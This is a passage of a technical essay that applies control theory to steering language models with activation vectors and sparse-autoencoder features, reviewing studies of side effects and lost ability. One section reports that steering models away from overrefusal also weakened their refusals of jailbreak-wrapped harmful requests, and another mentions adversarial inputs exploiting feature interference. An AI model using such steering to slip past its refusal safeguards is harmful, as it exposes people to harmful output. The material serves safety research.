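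Controlling a system with little energy therefore conflicts with keeping the effects local. For a single actuator, the diagonal entry Wⱼⱼ of the Gramian is the sum, over all steps, of the squared effect that a unit pulse from the actuator has on variable j. The energy needed to change variable j by one unit, with everything else back at zero at the end, is at least 1/Wⱼⱼ. For the heater in the first room and the temperature of the third, Wⱼⱼ is 0.0001, so the energy must be at least 10,000 (it is 39,569). An actuator that can control a variable with little energy will also disturb it easily when the operator is trying to do something else.

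In most networks, distant targets take the most energy to control. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) reports that when an engineer picks actuators and targets at random, the few targets farthest from any actuator account for most of the energy. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that energy grows exponentially with the length of the longest chain leading away from an input, and suggests placing extra inputs along these chains.

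Alizadeh Darbandi, Fornito and Ghasemi (2024) applied this idea to the brain in *The impact of input node placement*. They scanned seven healthy adults and modelled each brain as a network of 90 regions joined by nerve fibres. Apart from a few isolated regions, any single region could in theory control the whole network. But on their energy measure, the best and worst regions in the same brain differed by a factor of up to about 4,000. The best regions were within three links of every other region, and the worst were up to five links away. They then looked for the smallest set of inputs that would put every region at most one link from an input. This set contained 8% to 12% of the regions, and by their measure, using it was nearly as good as driving all 90. Adding the best-connected regions one by one took 21% to 67% of the regions to reach the same coverage, because those regions are mostly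 linked to each other and leave the outlying ones uncovered.

The finding about placement is useful, but I would not read "10% is nearly as good as all" as a claim about worst-case energy. The Gramians were too close to singular to invert reliably, so Alizadeh Darbandi and colleagues used the trace of W, where a higher trace is supposed to mean easier control. But a few directions that are very easy to reach can make the trace large even when other directions cannot be reached. In the three-room building, the trace over three hours is 2.15 for the middle heater and 2.10 for the heater in the first room, even though the middle heater cannot control the building at all. The trace is also a sum with one term per actuator, so a tenth of the regions picked at random would on average have a tenth of the full trace. That is a gap of 1 on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, which is small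 compared with the differences of up to 3.6 between single regions in one brain.

### Long detours

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, studied the path that a system takes between its starting state and its target. Their smallest example has two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = x₁

The actuator pushes only on x₁. Suppose x₁ starts at 1, and the operator wants to lower x₂ slightly and then return x₁ to 1. Since x₂ falls only while x₁ is negative, x₁ has to drop below zero and come back, however small the change in x₂.

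In any controllable linear system, if a variable has no actuator of its own and is rising, the operator can lower it only by first changing other variables enough to reverse its direction. Sun and Motter simulated random networks of 100 nodes, with targets only 0.01 away from the starting state. With actuators on 15% of the nodes, the system's path to the target averaged about 100,000 in length. Adding actuators made the paths shorter.

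A system that starts at rest is an exception, because its path shrinks along with the distance to the target, though the path can still be long relative to that distance. If the heater in the first room needs a swing of 100 degrees to warm the third room by one degree, it still needs a swing of one degree to warm it by a hundredth of a degree. Steering a language model resembles this case, at least in the linear approximation, because δh is zero before steering.

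Long paths are a particular problem for engineers who use a linear model of a nonlinear system, because the model is accurate only near the state at which they fitted it. The linear plan fails if the path leaves that region, and Sun and Motter point out that the path may have to leave it even if both ends are inside.

Sun and Motter found that computers often cannot calculate the inputs needed to reach a target state, even in purely linear networks. One actuator was theoretically enough for every network they simulated, but the computed inputs always missed the target when there were few actuators. They almost always reached it once the share of driven nodes passed a threshold of roughly 20%. Higher numerical precision would lower this threshold only slightly. Sun and Motter conclude that an engineer has to accept either inputs spread across the network or paths that travel far through the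 state space.

### Spillover into motions the design ignores

Unlike the models in the examples so far, an engineer's model of a large flexible structure leaves out some of the ways the structure can move. A satellite's solar array can vibrate in many patterns, called modes, and an onboard computer can track only some of them. In *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, a report to NASA on a proposed satellite that would beam solar power to Earth, Balas (1981) describes how the controller calculates a force to correct the modes in its model, but the force acts on the whole structure and excites the other modes too, an effect called control spillover. The sensors also pick up the ignored modes, which then influence the next command. Together, these two effects can make the structure unstable.

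In *Improved residual mode separation for finite-dimensional control of PDEs* (2023), a controller designed for five modes of a beam met its performance guarantee in a calculation that included only those five, but not in one that included 50. *Experimental Control of Simultaneously Excited Structural Modes* describes a test on a real beam fixed at one end. A controller designed only for the second mode reduced that mode's vibration but made the first mode less stable. Another controller with the same target, designed to leave the first and third modes alone, also reduced the second mode's vibration and did not affect the other two.

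Suppose a beam of length one is hinged at both ends. A force f at distance p from one end pushes on mode j with strength f sin(jπp). How many actuators does an engineer need to push on mode 1 without disturbing modes 2 and 3?

| Forces | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at p = 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 at p = 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 at p = 1/3 and 0.5 at p = 2/3 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

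No single actuator can push mode 1 without also pushing mode 2 or mode 3. Mode 2 is still only at the middle of the beam, where mode 3 moves as much as it does anywhere. Two actuators can avoid both modes, because their pushes on mode 2 cancel, but they push mode 5 exactly as hard as mode 1.

Controlling each modelled mode independently rules out spillover among those modes. Nguyen and Fang write in *Optimal control of large space structures via generalized inverse matrix* that this requires as many actuators as the model has modes, and that a faithful model has very many. *Modal control of structural systems* also links spillover to having few sensors and actuators.

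### How many actuators it takes to protect something

An example with two actuators shows the difference between sparsity and protection. Let the inputs be u₁ and u₂. The target changes by u₁ + 0.5u₂ and has to rise by 1. A quantity the operator wants to protect changes by 0.4u₁ + 0.8u₂.

| Plan | Input | Energy | Change in protected quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest input | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
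| Actuator 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Actuator 2 alone | (0, 2) | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Both, chosen to protect | (4/3, −2/3) | 2.22 | 0 |

Sparse control is not always safer, although it looks safer if you compare only the top two rows. Using actuator 2 alone is just as sparse as using actuator 1 alone, but it does the most harm. The plan that does no harm uses both actuators. It pushes harder with actuator 1 and uses actuator 2 to cancel the side effect, so it needs more than twice the energy of actuator 1 alone.

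Now suppose that actuator 1 has no effect on the protected quantity, so the second pair of weights is (0, 0.8). Using actuator 1 alone then leaves the protected quantity unchanged, while the smallest input still moves it by 0.32. The sparse plan is the right one here, and an operator who set out to protect the quantity would choose the same plan. If the weights are instead (0.8, 0.4), proportional to the target's own weights, every plan that raises the target by 1 also raises the protected quantity by 0.8.

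The general condition is as follows. Let the vector a hold the actuators' effects on the target, and let each row of a matrix P hold their effects on one protected quantity. The operator needs an input u with

aᵀu = 1 and Pu = 0

Such an input exists exactly when a is not a weighted sum of the rows of P. If there are r protected quantities and the weights have no special pattern, the input needs r + 1 actuators, one for each protected quantity and one more to move the target. The beam needed two instead of three only because of where its actuators were placed.

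If the operator may use only some of the actuators, the same condition applies only to their columns. With a single actuator the condition is very strict, because that actuator must have no effect on any protected quantity. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours. In a linear approximation, changing one of them while holding the other 66 still would generally take 67 directions. A single direction would work only if it had zero effect on all 66.

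With more than r + 1 actuators, the operator can choose among harmless inputs. *Actuator matrix design* (2024), a Mikroniek article on precision machines, notes that engineers with spare actuators often calculate inputs with a pseudo-inverse, which picks the lowest-energy solution of the many that produce the same motion. In the example, the pseudo-inverse gives (0.8, 0.4) if the operator specifies only the target, and (4/3, −2/3) if the operator also requires the protected quantity to stay at zero.

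Adding actuators never increases the least harm an operator can do for a given effect, because the operator can leave the new ones off. A sparse plan therefore can't do less harm than the least harmful plan that can use every actuator and has the same effect. It can only do less harm than a dense plan chosen for another reason, such as using the least energy.

The best dense plan may be impossible if the actuators are too weak. Suppose neither actuator in the example can supply more than 1. The harmless plan needs 4/3 from actuator 1, so it is no longer possible. Adding a third actuator identical to the first would make it possible again, with inputs of 2/3, −2/3 and 2/3. *H2/H∞ Optimal Control with Sparse Sensing and Actuation* (2024) reports a similar effect in a simulated structure of bars and cables, which needed three more actuators to meet the same performance requirements once the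 peak inputs were capped.

The operator also has to know P. Without that knowledge, whether sparsity is a sensible precaution depends on how the side effects are distributed. If every actuator has random, independent effects of similar size on every protected quantity, the expected squared harm is proportional to the energy of the input. The lowest-energy input is then the safest, and it is usually dense. This agrees with the damage formula of Nguyen and colleagues for evenly spread features.

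Using fewer actuators may instead concentrate the side effects. Suppose there are 100 actuators, and each unit of input to one of them moves the target by one unit and also moves a separate protected quantity by one unit. Moving the target by one unit with a single actuator changes one protected quantity by 1. Dividing the input equally among all 100 changes every protected quantity by 0.01. The sparse plan disturbs fewer quantities, but the sum of its squared changes is 100 times larger. An operator should prefer it only if many tiny disturbances are worse than one large one.

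### Systems in which effects stay close

The case for sparse control is strongest in systems made of weakly connected parts. Pasqualetti and colleagues propose dividing such a network into clusters and putting an actuator on every node connected to another cluster, plus any others needed to make each cluster controllable. The actuators at the boundaries cancel the influence of other clusters, so each cluster behaves as if it were isolated. The energy needed for control then depends on how easy each cluster is to control and how strongly the clusters are connected, and it need not grow with the size of the network. But this method can require many actuators. A ring of 24 nodes divided into six clusters of four has 12 boundary nodes, so at least half the nodes need actuators.

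Many real networks have no clear clusters, but their interactions weaken with distance. In *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks*, Duan, Nishikawa and Motter (2022) define a distance between nodes that grows as the coupling between them weakens. They give each node a neighbourhood large enough that its coupling to any node outside is weaker than 5% of its strongest coupling. In all the real and simulated networks they examined, the average neighbourhood contained less than 5% of the nodes, and in nearly 90% of the networks it contained less than 1%.

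In such a network, an actuator mainly affects its own neighbourhood. If the target lies entirely within one neighbourhood and everything worth protecting is far away, a few nearby actuators can control the target with little effect elsewhere. Researchers hope for this situation when they steer with a few latent features. It requires the target to be compact and only weakly connected to the rest of the system, and using few actuators doesn't guarantee either condition.

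Duan and colleagues prove that the energy needed to drive a whole network to its hardest target state rises almost exponentially with the distance from the actuators to the most remote node, so every node needs an actuator nearby. They tested their placement method with 2,500 actuators on a power grid of 3,907 generators, and with 600 on a brain network of 638 areas. They chose these numbers for the tests, and smaller ones might have worked. Still, 600 of 638 areas is 94%, far more than the 10% in the study of 90 brain regions, which did not measure the worst case.

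Duan and colleagues also show that, in these networks, the best possible controller keeps a disturbance near the place where it began, and does so with inputs that are themselves nearby. Their argument uses system level synthesis, a theory in which engineers design the system's responses directly instead of starting with the gains K. Let φ(t) be the state t steps after a disturbance, and h(t) the inputs at that step. The two have to satisfy

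φ(t+1) = Aφ(t) + Bh(t)

Within this limit, the engineer can demand that φ stay at zero outside a chosen neighbourhood.

In the three-room building, suppose sunlight warms the third room by one degree. Without any control, an hour later the first room is unaffected, the second is 0.1 degrees warmer and the third is 0.8 degrees warmer. To keep the disturbance out of the second room, the operator has to remove 0.1 units of heat there, which is impossible with a heater only in the third room. Containing an effect therefore requires actuators around its edge as well as at its centre.

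Duan and colleagues use this locality to simplify the controller. Each actuator responds only to measurements from its own neighbourhood, which greatly reduces computation and communication. The resulting controller has sparse links between sensors and actuators, even when most nodes have an actuator.

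## Why does steering one latent feature disturb others?

A latent feature would be a good local actuator if adding its decoder direction d_f affected little besides the intended behaviour, but being a single dictionary entry does not ensure this. Adding d_f generally changes every coordinate of the residual stream, so later layers receive a dense vector like any other.

The number of nonzero entries in d_f matters little in itself, because side effects depend on how much d_f overlaps with the other decoder directions. If you rotated the coordinate axes so that d_f had only one nonzero entry, its angles to those directions would stay the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly notes that a rotation changes which features each neuron responds to, but not how much the features overlap.

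### How far one push spreads

Let φ_j(h) be the activation of some other feature j, at the same layer or a later one. For a small push, Duan (not the Duan who studied localized networks) approximates the change in j by

Δφ_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h)ᵀd_f

The gradient ∇φ_j(h) lists how strongly feature j responds to a small change in each entry of h. To first order, steering changes feature j by α times the component of this gradient along d_f, which is zero only if the gradient and d_f are at right angles. A single actuator has to meet the same condition for every quantity the operator wants to protect. In 4,096 dimensions, d_f can be at right angles to at most 4,095 independent directions, and a large dictionary may have 131,072 features.

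In the simplest case, feature j is at the same layer, its gradient is its own decoder direction, and all directions have length one. The push on j is then α times the cosine of the angle between its direction and the steered feature's. At α = 8, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 moves by 2.4. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so a random feature moves by only about 0.125. Over 131,072 such features, however, the squared pushes add up to about 8² × 131,072/4,096, or 2,048, and the square root of that sum is about 45. The damage formula of Nguyen and colleagues also gives 2,048 for this push if we add up the squared changes instead of averaging them.

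Choosing directions that overlap less would hardly help. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the squared cosines between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m for d unit-length directions in m dimensions. Here that minimum is 31 per feature, compared with 32 for random directions, so the best possible dictionary would lower the 45 only to about 44.5 on average.

Most of these small pushes don't change the features' activations, because an SAE feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose an inactive feature switches on only if a push raises its input by more than 0.5. The random pushes follow a bell curve, which gives the following numbers.

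| α | Typical push on a random feature | Random features switched on, out of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | about 4 |
| 12 | 0.19 | about 500 |
| 16 | 0.25 | about 3,000 |

Doubling α from 8 to 16 doubles each push but switches on about 700 times as many features. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but other thresholds give a similarly steep rise at some strength. A weak push can therefore seem to disturb almost no other features, even if a push twice as strong in the same direction would disturb many more.

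Features in real dictionaries also overlap with their closest neighbours much more than features in random ones do. In the 32,768-feature dictionary that Duan used for Llama-3.1-8B, the sampled features had an average absolute cosine of 0.26 with their closest neighbours. In a random dictionary of that size, even the single closest neighbour would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.07.

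### Why the directions overlap

Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so if a model uses more, some have to overlap. Write h as the sum of its active features plus a remainder e that no feature accounts for. Measuring h along the direction of feature i then gives

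d_iᵀh = z_i + Σ (d_iᵀd_j) z_j + d_iᵀe

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the value of feature i, and the second is cross-talk from the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only one feature is active, the other two get negative readings, and setting those readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, the same as when no feature is active. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once.

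Steering one feature can change the readings for others. Suppose feature 2 is active with a value of 1, and a researcher adds feature 1 with strength α. The reading for feature 2 falls to 1 − α/2, and the reading for feature 1 is α − 1/2. At α = 1, both readings are 0.5. At α = 2, the reading for feature 2 is zero, even though the researcher only added feature 1. Subtracting a feature can raise the readings for others. If no feature is active and the researcher subtracts one unit of feature 1, the readings for features 2 and 3 both rise to 0.5.

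Most features are inactive on natural inputs, which keeps cross-talk manageable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can craft inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produces. Strong steering probably creates such combinations unintentionally, especially if it keeps a feature active at every token, whatever the text is about.

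### What the dictionary leaves out

The remainder e is substantial. In SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share to the number of features N as 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317). This gives 31% for 16,384 features and 25% for 131,072, and the curve levels off at about 19%. Nobody knows whether 19% is a real limit or a product of the fitted curve.

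Researchers usually add the remainder back when they steer, so it does no damage by itself. But it limits what they can detect, because a push along d_f also moves parts of the stream that no feature describes, and a count of disturbed features misses those changes.

Disturbances to other features could matter even if they account for little variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into two parts. The first, a combination of 16 directions chosen for their effect on the model's output words, held 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did this in 5%.

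### Two dictionaries for the same layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if a single feature in the other SAE matched both its encoder and decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,072 features each, trained on a feedforward network inside Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%. SAEs with more features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

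More recent results make this look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Removing even a large number of these unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions. The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. An older training method left only 0.3% of features this unstable, although at similar sparsity its SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

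The choice of dictionary affects how sparse an intervention appears. For example, two SAEs can represent the same plane with different pairs of features, one pair pointing east and north, the other northeast and northwest. A push of length 1 to the east changes one feature in the first dictionary but two in the second, by 0.71 and −0.71. The push and its effect on the model are the same in both cases, so the claim that an intervention changes only one feature is partly a claim about the dictionary.

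Features that count as shared can also have different side effects. The usual threshold for counting two features as shared allows their decoder directions to have a cosine of 0.7, though many shared pairs are closer. At that cosine, a push of 8 along one direction moves the residual stream by 5.6 along the other and by 5.7 at right angles to it.

A convincing label also doesn't show that the model itself uses a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or kept its decoder directions close to them. These SAEs scored up to 0.87 on a test of how well labels predict activations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Makelov and colleagues used a stricter test, editing a known circuit through a few features, and found that a frozen decoder did much worse than a trained one, so training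 does seem to find useful directions.

### Predicting which features steer cleanly

If side effects come from overlaps, a researcher should be able to predict them before steering, from the dictionary and the model's ordinary activity. Duan tested this on 300 features in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a different type of SAE or SAE collection for each model. Each intervention pushed the model's activations by α = 1 along the feature's decoder direction at the last token of a 48-token passage. For each feature, some passages activated it strongly, some were random, and some activated it barely or not at all.

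Duan measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average cosine, ignoring signs, between the change in the model's output scores in one passage and the average change over all passages. It equals 1 if the feature always moves the scores along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of features in a second SAE, usually a few layers later, that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in output scores. Duan counted only features in a fixed panel of frequently active ones.

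The predictors came in several families. Decoder geometry included the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and crowding (the average cosine with the nearest decoder directions). Activation statistics described how often and how unevenly the feature fires, and co-activation statistics which features fire with it. The direct-logit footprint was how d_f would change the output scores if the remaining layers did nothing. A regression on all of these except activation strength ranked unseen features better than firing frequency alone. Its rank correlation, averaged over eight measures of steering, was higher by 0.39 in GPT-2-small, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama.

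Duan then applied the regression to features it had not been fitted on, and selected 25 to 32 that were predicted to be clean and the same number that were predicted to be messy. Duan steered both groups on fresh text. Each pair in the table lists the clean group first.

| Setting | Strongest single predictor | Stability | Collateral per unit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | crowding | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
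| Pythia-70M | direct-logit footprint | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | length of encoder vector | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct-logit footprint | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The Llama result is the most useful one for choosing features with few side effects. The clean group disturbed 26% fewer features per unit of effect, and the two groups changed the output scores by almost exactly the same amount, so weaker steering does not explain the difference. For changes of that size, this means roughly 2.7 disturbed features for the clean group and 3.6 for the other, out of a panel of 1,024. With a 128K dictionary for the same model, however, the gap shrank to 0.248 against 0.293 and was no longer statistically significant.

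No single predictor carried over to all four settings. Crowding was the best predictor of collateral spread in GPT-2-small, with a rank correlation of 0.47, but in Pythia the whole set of geometric predictors was almost useless. Someone with a new model or dictionary therefore has to steer a sample of features and fit a new regression, which is still less work than steering every feature. Ong and colleagues found a similar mix of general and specific patterns for dense vectors, in which how much a behaviour shifts depends largely on the behaviour itself, but whether it rises or falls depends on which other behaviour is being steered.

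Collateral also depended on the steering strength, α. In a further test on GPT-2-small, doubling α from 0.5 to 1 raised the clean group's collateral per unit effect from 0.76 to 1.71. The number of disturbed features therefore grew much faster than the effect, as one would expect if many features were just below a threshold. At α = 2, the clean group no longer had significantly less collateral than the messy one.

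These experiments count any change in the output scores as an effect, wanted or not. They can identify features that disturb less for a given amount of change, but not features that shift a particular behavior, such as refusal, with the least disturbance to everything else.

### One direction, many effects

Even the clean group in Llama had a stability of only 0.22, so the same feature changed the output very differently from one passage to another. In the first-order formula, d_f is fixed, but the gradient depends on h, which depends on the text.

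Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed a feature in each of many contexts where it was active and recorded how the output scores changed. They then tested whether these changes pointed in one direction, pointed both ways along one line, formed a few clusters, spanned a few dimensions, or had no simple shape. All the experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE with about 65,000 features.

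Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data for the analysis, and only 25 always changed the output in the same direction. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14% and 36% of the features analyzed had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions. Hoang and colleagues also looked at features that were active whenever the model copied a word, applied a rule given in the prompt, or translated a word. Of 239 such selections, 3 had a consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different output scores each time.

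These figures don't show that most effects are random, because the test for a consistent direction is strict and many features did not fit any of the categories. Removing a feature takes away only what was already there, whereas steering often activates a feature in contexts where it would normally be inactive. If anything, I expect the effects of steering to vary more. Side effects measured on one set of prompts may therefore poorly predict those on another.

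Hoang and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on counts of disturbed features. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in the prompt and answer with the matching label. Removing nine features that were active in nearly every example cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A steering push that suppressed the first nine would cause very little disturbance by Duan's measure, but the model would lose most of its ability to do the task.

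### Does crowding make a feature easier to steer, or dirtier?

Pushing along a crowded direction moves many neighbouring features, which could make steering easier, increase the side effects, or both. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether crowding makes steering easier. For each of 75 to 300 features related to refusal, they looked for the smallest steering strength α that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

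Crowded features generally needed a weaker push. In Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between the required strength and a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours was −0.546. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest correlation was only −0.266, with the cosine of the single nearest neighbour. In Qwen3-8B, there was no relation among the features that reached the target, and those that never reached it tended to be more crowded. Crowding helped predict which features needed a stronger push than others, but hardly helped predict how strong a push each one needed. The measurements were noisy because the keyword test missed over 40% of refusals.

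Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded feature also activates its neighbours, and that this helps if the neighbours promote refusal too. The neighbours of easy-to-steer features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer ones. But steering changes the later layers' input only by αd_f, so the neighbours contribute nothing separate. A feature surrounded by refusal-related directions is probably close to the refusal direction itself, which might be enough to explain why it is easy to steer.

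The evidence that steering a crowded feature causes more side effects comes mainly from GPT-2-small, where crowded features disturbed more of the later features at the same α. In Pythia, crowded features were also less stable. Khan and colleagues left side effects for future work, so neither study measured both ease of steering and side effects on the same features. Since a crowded feature may need a smaller α, comparing features at equal α could overstate how much more it disturbs others.

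Suppose a crowded feature raises refusal by ten points at α = 3 and an isolated one at α = 5. The crowded feature's cosine with each of its 50 nearest neighbours is 0.3, and the isolated feature's is 0.15. Both belong to a dictionary of 131,072 features whose other directions are random.

| | Crowded feature, α = 3 | Isolated feature, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Push on each near neighbour | 0.9 | 0.75 |
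| Typical push on any other feature | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Root-sum-square over all features | 18 | 29 |

When both features are steered to equal effect, the crowded one disturbs its neighbours slightly more than the isolated one does, and everything else less. Its root-sum-square disturbance is smaller. If only pushes above 0.8 count, it does more damage, because it disturbs 50 features and the isolated one disturbs none. If its neighbours all promote refusal, most of what it does to them is part of the intended effect. Whether crowding does harm at equal effect therefore depends on what the neighbours do, which cannot be determined from their cosines alone.

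## How much ability does steering cost an aligned model?

Measured losses in ability range from almost nothing to more than half of a model's score on school arithmetic. The range is wide largely because researchers steered at different strengths and tested different abilities, so a loss figure means little without those two details.

### Dense vectors within a loss limit

Raj tested dense vectors on four instruction-tuned models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct), capping the accuracy loss at one, three or five points. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, both up and down in each model, which makes 56 cases.

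For each model and behaviour, Raj first picked the layer at which steering changed the behaviour most, without considering its effect on abilities. Raj then tried strengths of up to 2 in each direction at that layer and measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene). A strength qualified only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the loss limit on all three tests. Raj chose the qualifying strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or left the model unsteered if none qualified. Raj then kept the layer and strength fixed and repeated every measurement on new questions. A case passed if the behaviour still shifted and all three tests still met the limit.

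| Loss limit | Cases steered, out of 56 | Cases that survived | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The effects on behaviour carried over to new questions. Raj measured them as the change in the probability that the model gives to one of two offered answers. Across all the frozen settings, the average change was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the strength and 0.124 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length changed it by only about 0.001. At the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 kept ability within the limit on new questions.

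Some of those failures may be due to chance, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 6% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the lower confidence bound is more than one point below zero, so the case fails at the one-point margin. The results at the three-point margin are more informative, because chance alone is much less likely to cause a failure there.

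Settings that passed the three tests still weakened other abilities on average. Raj took the settings chosen for the three-point limit and tested two abilities he had not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K figure is rough because Raj used the same 64 questions in every case, so ten points is six or seven questions, and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a statistically clear drop. But both losses tended to be larger where the push was longer relative to the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for text prediction.

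GSM8K may be more fragile because the model has to write out a solution, whereas in the three protected tests it only compares given answers. An early mistake in a written solution becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it.

Open-ended answers also raised doubts about the benefit. Raj had another model score answers to 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average score was 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when steered up, as intended. For refusal, steering down lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering up also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 comparisons, all with Llama 3.1, because at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, so the scores omit some of the worst damage.

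### Three kinds of specificity

General benchmarks can also miss damage to behaviours closely related to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, which is how well a method avoids changing anything but its target. A method has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves behaviours close to the target, and robust specificity if it still preserves those nearby behaviours in unfamiliar conditions, such as an attack.

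Their example is overrefusal, in which a safety-trained model refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. The goal is to make the model answer more of these requests while still refusing those that really are harmful. They tested five ways of steering with dense directions on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests.

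Steering generally improved the targeted behavior. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, answered 68% of the harmless but suspicious requests before steering, and the five methods raised this by 16 to 32 points. Goyal and Daumé report that only one combination of method and model caused a statistically significant loss of general specificity. In that case, a trained steering vector lowered Qwen-2.5-7B from 62% to 33% on MMLU and from 19% to 2% on GSM8K, while raising compliance with harmless requests by only 4 points.

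The other combinations may still have done some harm. Each test used 500 questions, and MMLU falls of 7 and 8 points on Llama-3.1-8B did not count as significant, though losses of that size would exceed even Raj's loosest limit. Gemma-2-2B scored zero on GSM8K before steering, mostly because it did not follow the required answer format, so its unchanged score is not evidence that steering did not harm its arithmetic.

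Control specificity was mostly good. On plainly worded harmful requests, safety scores usually moved by a few points, and the largest fall was 10 points. Robust specificity failed for every model and method. When the same requests came with jailbreak text, safety scores fell by 5 to 30 points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest falls, from 55% to between 25% and 36%. These figures come from versions of the methods designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé found similar results without that precaution.

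They suggest that jailbreak text makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the model, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests also pushes it towards answering jailbreaks. This would be hard to detect with MMLU or ordinary harmful requests. Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's refusals, and Yang and colleagues list changes in refusal among the side effects found in earlier studies.

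### Unreliable vectors cost more

An average effect can hide prompts where steering does nothing or does the opposite of what the operator wants. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work that called some concepts "anti-steerable" because adding their vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes of unreliable steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each vector was an average of activation differences. Vectors were more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

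The less the activation differences agree, the less a push along their average moves the model along a typical example's own difference. Suppose each difference has length one and any two of them have a cosine of c on average. With many examples, their average has a length of √c, and each difference has an average cosine of √c with it. If c is 0.25, a push of length one along the average moves the model by 0.5 along a typical example's own difference and by 0.87 at right angles to it. If c is 0.04, the useful part shrinks to 0.2 and the rest grows to 0.98.

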